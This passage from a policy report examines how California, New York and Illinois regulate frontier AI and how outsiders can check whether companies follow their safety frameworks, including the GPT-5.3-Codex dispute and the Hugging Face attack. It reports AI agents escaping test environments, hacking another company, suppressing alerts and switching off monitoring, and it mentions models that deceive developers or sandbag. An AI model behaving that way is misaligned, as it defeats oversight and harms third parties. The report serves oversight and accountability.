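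The definition of an incident could lead to the same problem as in New York City. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists four kinds of incident. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

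If a model escapes and breaks into another company without hurting anyone, the developer first has to judge whether the last part of the definition applies. If the state receives no report, it may not know whether nothing serious happened or the developer decided that nothing qualified. One solution would be to require brief reports of all escapes from test environments. The office would receive many trivial reports, but it would no longer depend on the developer's judgement of what was serious.

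An incident report also has to reach someone who can use it. The report contains the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. An official reading it probably can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem. She would need an AI specialist to call, permission to question the company, and a quick way to alert the attorney general's office. An emergency agency knows how to run a reporting system, but it may have to find the specialist elsewhere.

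The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active. In September, his office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and at the end of the month it sent OpenAI a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the department is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta is also building AI expertise within his office, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, which cites Reuters.

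On 16 November he sued OpenAI, less than four months after the company disclosed the attack. He sued under laws much older than SB 53, accusing the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and creating a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has cooperated with his office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

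This case suggests that a regulator can act before it has a large technical team. Bonta could use broad laws that his staff already knew, and OpenAI had published much of the evidence. But he still has to persuade a judge, which could take years, whereas the AI Office can order changes itself.

He also had trouble getting information. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than eighty times during testing. No court has tested these allegations, but a legal right to information is less useful if the company and the regulator disagree about how much to hand over.

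Bonta had a strong reason to act because the attack had a named victim and worldwide press coverage, but he also had reasons to hold back. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that AI companies brought California $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the boom helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. He would have much less reason to accept the political consequences of suing a company that quietly skipped a test. Routine inspections would make enforcement less dependent on scandals, but they need funding even in years when nothing goes wrong.

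### Laws that have yet to start

New York's law creates its new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Bank examiners are used to reading a company's internal plans and asking hard questions about them, which is much of what the law requires. The department will probably need to hire people who understand model testing, and the AI Office's experience suggests this could take more than a year. Applications for its lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following autumn.

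Illinois has longer to prepare, but its audits are harder to get right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that New York City's rules for *Local Law 144* left auditors to decide how to get access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. With the same discretion, one of Illinois's first auditors might spend a week reading an AI developer's documents while another spends several months testing its model, and both could call the result an audit.

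If Illinois does not settle these points before 2028, developers will be able to choose auditors who ask for less. The state also has to make sure there are enough qualified auditors. It could pay for trial audits in 2027, which would give auditors a reason to hire before the deadline. It could also ask the auditors what access they lacked, so that officials could correct the rules before companies have arranged their work around them.

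## Checking whether a framework is carried out

Regulators can demand a company's test records, though OpenAI and California disagree about how many the company has to hand over. Customers, journalists, investors and most legislators have to judge whether a company follows its framework using only what it publishes. Assessing the evidence for each commitment separately is more useful than giving a single verdict on the whole framework, because a company may test its models carefully but guard their weights badly.

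### Five steps of evidence

| Step | What an outsider looks for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Clear text | A promise so specific that two readers would agree on whether the company kept it | The promise may be clear but too easy to matter |
| Owner with resources | A named person or team with the staff, time and authority to do the work | The team may exist only on paper |
| Records | Dated logs or reports from the people who took the step | Staff can write them afterwards |
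| Independent confirmation | Someone the company does not control has checked the records or repeated the work | The company may choose what the checker sees |
| Effect on risk | Signs that harm has become less likely, such as attacks that now fail | Perhaps nobody has tried a serious attack |

Matching Michigan shows why the later steps matter. Many of its intensive care units could have pointed to a safety team and completed checklists, but it took outside observers to discover that some of these meant little.

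It is better to report the step at which the evidence stops than to average results across the five steps, because a well-written promise doesn't make up for a test that nobody ran.

### One test, from promise to effect

OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to assess its most capable models for dangerous abilities, and to have adequate safeguards in place before releasing any that reach the "high" level. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and for the first time treated a new model as "high" for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, contains a good deal of information that outsiders can use to check whether OpenAI followed the framework.

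This commitment is worded fairly clearly. A model counts as "high" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI chose three tests and set a threshold for each, which leaves specialists less room to argue about what counts as "reasonably hardened".

The Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership are responsible for the commitment. They review the results and decide what level a model has reached. Outsiders know much less about resources, such as how many people ran the tests and how long they had before launch.

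The records are detailed, and they are more believable because some of the details are unflattering. CVE-Bench tests whether the model can find and exploit weaknesses in web applications, and OpenAI admits that it ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. It also lists what its tests leave out, such as defenders who might notice an attack and stop it.

But these records are the company's own summary, which can leave out how close a decision was. OpenAI says its previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of "high" because it was not consistent enough, which OpenAI tests with CVE-Bench. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded in 87% of attempts on that test, and the new model in 90%. With 34 challenges and three attempts at each, the difference is about three successes in 102, which could easily be chance. OpenAI also considered other evidence, and in this case it chose the more cautious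 label. But a similar fluctuation in the other direction could leave a dangerous model below the "high" threshold, and outsiders would need the individual results to notice.

There is little public evidence from independent checks. CVE-Bench is a public test, so other researchers can run it, although the released model may refuse some of the tasks. OpenAI built its most realistic test, a simulated network called the Cyber Range, for its own use, so outsiders would need the company's cooperation to confirm the result.

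There is some evidence of an effect, because the result led OpenAI to switch on the safeguards for "high" models even though it was not certain that the model had reached that level. The test results cannot show whether the safeguards then stopped any attackers.

### What existing assessments measure

Several groups have scored companies on their safety commitments, but the scores cover different steps.

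*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI, is the most detailed assessment of the frameworks' texts. It has 65 criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governing the process. Each area counts for a quarter of the total score, and within an area, the criteria the researchers considered more important carry more weight. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "we may consider".

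Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The order of the top two depends on how the areas are weighted. If identifying and analysing risks counted twice as much as the other two areas, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about 32% to 31%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

Analysing risks was the weakest area, with ten of the twelve companies scoring below 22%. All scored below 25% for stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero for having a way to discover dangers not already on their lists. Scores for ownership of risk were also poor. At least half the companies scored nothing for having an executive dedicated to risk, and seven scored nothing for involving internal auditors.

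All these figures describe what companies wrote, and Stelling and colleagues did not examine whether anyone followed the frameworks or whether the promised processes were any good. A company could score well for having a threshold even if it set that threshold far too high. The benchmark is also deliberately demanding, since it comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have managed risks for decades.

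A study of an older set of promises comes closer to measuring what companies do. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as testing models before release, protecting their weights and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

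Two team members independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement arose because the commitments were worded too vaguely for careful readers to agree on whether a company had met them.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, and Apple did worst with 13.3%, although it had signed a year after the first companies. Three of the indicators concern red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They measure whether the company's own staff did it, whether outsiders did it, and whether it covered all the risks named in the commitment. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for coverage.

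Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. It also reports that none of the other five companies scored above two thirds. If so, the average could be at most 21%, and only the lower figure can be right.

| Assessment | What it scores | Highest and lowest | Steps it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
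| Stelling and colleagues | The texts of twelve frameworks | Anthropic 34%, Cohere 8% | Clear text, and ownership on paper |
| Wang and colleagues | Sixteen companies' published evidence of what they did | OpenAI 83.3%, Apple 13.3% | Mostly records |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Broader safety practice, including much beyond frameworks | Anthropic first, Mistral last | A mixture |

OpenAI's 33% measures its framework against the standards of nuclear power, while its 83% measures its publications against a three-page list of loosely worded commitments. The higher second score therefore does not mean that OpenAI does more than it promises.

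The ranking of companies depends on what the assessor counts. Meta's framework scored 21% and Google DeepMind's scored 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers wider practice, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has also rated DeepMind above Meta. An earlier edition of the index combined 33 indicators from six areas, so a company's overall grade is weak evidence of whether it kept any particular promise.

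The index is useful for comparing companies, and the other two assessments are useful for finding gaps in texts and disclosures. None of the three audits whether companies followed their frameworks, so they can't settle how the frameworks affect harm, which Bengio and colleagues found to be uncertain.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The release of GPT-5.3-Codex also led to the first public accusation that a company had broken California's SB 53, which had been in force for about five weeks. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the claim and the company's reply.

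The accusation came from the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, and concerned a separate commitment from the one to test the model. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for some models with "high" cyber ability, in case the model itself deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. Such a failure could be illegal, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

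OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards are necessary only if high cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card.

Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, rejected this explanation. After reading the documents, he wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

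OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about the model's autonomy. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests while it develops better ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped international rankings for completing tasks without help.

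If the safeguards were missing, OpenAI complied only if it had read the framework correctly and the model lacked long-range autonomy. A judge who gave the first a 60% chance and the second an independent 80% chance would put the chance of compliance at 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%.

OpenAI's defence is weaker on autonomy, because it seems to have used two standards of proof. It treated the model's cyber ability as "high" because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because its tests had not demonstrated it. If it had applied the cautious standard to both, it would probably have needed the extra safeguards even on its own reading of the framework.

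OpenAI also described GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks" and make steady progress on them. This description makes the critics' doubts reasonable, though the ability may fall short of what the framework means by long-range autonomy, since a model can work for hours on a program under a user's direction without being able to manage on its own.

The Midas Project could not take the question to court itself. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports that SB 53 gives private parties no right to sue over a company's failure to comply. The decision to go to court therefore belonged to the attorney general, whose office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

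By early December 2026, ten months later, no official finding on the claim appears to have been made public. The state's November lawsuit against OpenAI is about the Hugging Face attack and relies on older laws. The attorney general's silence on GPT-5.3-Codex could mean that his office found no breach, never investigated, or is still investigating. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

The evidence for this commitment stops at the first step. An auditor with full access could find out which safeguards were running on 5 February, but would still not know what the framework required. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by testing the rule on a hypothetical model with high cyber ability and uncertain autonomy. It could also have reworded the rule before the release, as SB 53 allows.

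Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the possible breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. But the dispute shows that even such a light law is hard to enforce if a company can decide what its plan means in the same document that announces the release.

### When silence and publicity mislead

A company that publishes nothing may still be carrying out its commitments. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero for protecting their model weights probably have good security but don't describe it in detail, because that would help a thief. Of the companies' commitments to the White House, only the one on public reporting included a promise to publish evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their search could miss documents that companies had removed or made hard to find.

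Security concerns do not justify disclosing nothing, however. At least one company earned each of the three points for protecting weights, so companies can disclose something safely. Anthropic, for example, indicated that it had a programme against insider threats. Revealing that such a programme exists helps a thief far less than explaining how it works.

Published promises and evidence can also make a company look better than it is. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share its evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a safety report. The draft of that framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber ability, and xAI left the thresholds out of the final version, which it published the month after releasing the model.

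Some high scores in the White House study have a similar weakness. The average for labelling AI-made sound and images was 92%, partly because half the companies made no such models and received the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other practices worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

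Suppose that ten of twenty developers test their models properly, and that six of these ten publish convincing evidence. Of the ten that do not test properly, three publish documents that look just as good. Seeing such documents from a developer would raise the probability that it tests properly from one half to two thirds.

| | Test properly | Do not test properly | Share that test properly |
|---|---|---|---|
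| Publish convincing evidence | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Publish nothing convincing | 4 | 7 | 36% |

An assessor who trusts every publisher and distrusts everyone else misjudges seven of the twenty. If a law then makes all twenty publish, and the careless ones produce equally convincing documents, the assessor can no longer tell them apart and is back to being right 50% of the time. If inspections instead deter two of the three misleading publishers, six of the remaining seven (86%) are trustworthy. Mandatory publication is therefore much more useful when somebody checks the documents.

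Records can also mislead people inside the company. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its experimental models under constant oversight, but that it missed signs its agents had escaped and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in court. But according to the Associated Press, OpenAI itself reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. A manager who saw no alerts could have honestly reported that nothing was wrong.

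### What an outside review would have to do

A compliance review checks whether the company did what its framework requires, which is different from testing the model. An outside tester may find that a model is safe even though the company skipped its own test, or dangerous even though the company followed every rule. METR and the other evaluators now entering AI companies could do both, so readers need to know which one a report describes.

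Reviewers need a full list of releases, including models that only employees use, because a company could otherwise leave out the ones it did not test. The reviewers, not the company, also have to choose which releases to examine, since the company could pick only those it had tested. Suppose a developer ships 50 updates in a year and skips the required test on five. A reviewer who examines ten updates at random has about a 69% chance of including at least one of the five, and examining twenty raises the chance to about 93%.

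For each release in the sample, the reviewer can compare the test date with the date of the launch decision. The original logs are better evidence than a summary. Interviews can reveal whether the people who ran the test had enough time and whether anyone pressed them to change the result. The reviewer should also check that the monitoring was working at the time.

A confidential review could partly resolve the conflict between security and openness. The reviewer would see how the company protects its model weights and publish only a judgement and an account of what the company refused to show. Readers would have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the company can't dismiss the reviewer or rewrite the report.

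Lawmakers can make sure there are records to review. In August 2026, OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such a rule would create evidence about some of the most dangerous work, which now happens out of public view, but the state would still have to decide who may see that evidence.

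A lawsuit can also make records public. In *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, Myrow (2026) quotes the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, who expects that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of the Hugging Face attack. But the public may learn little if the two sides settle, and a lawsuit usually begins only after something has gone badly wrong.

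Outsiders can test some safeguards without this access. Researchers can send a released model disguised requests for help with a weapon, count how many get through, and repeat the test after each update. The results would be evidence of how well the filter works, even if the company published nothing about who built it or when. This method can't show whether the weights are secure against theft or whether anyone monitors models during training, so checking those commitments requires access inside the company.
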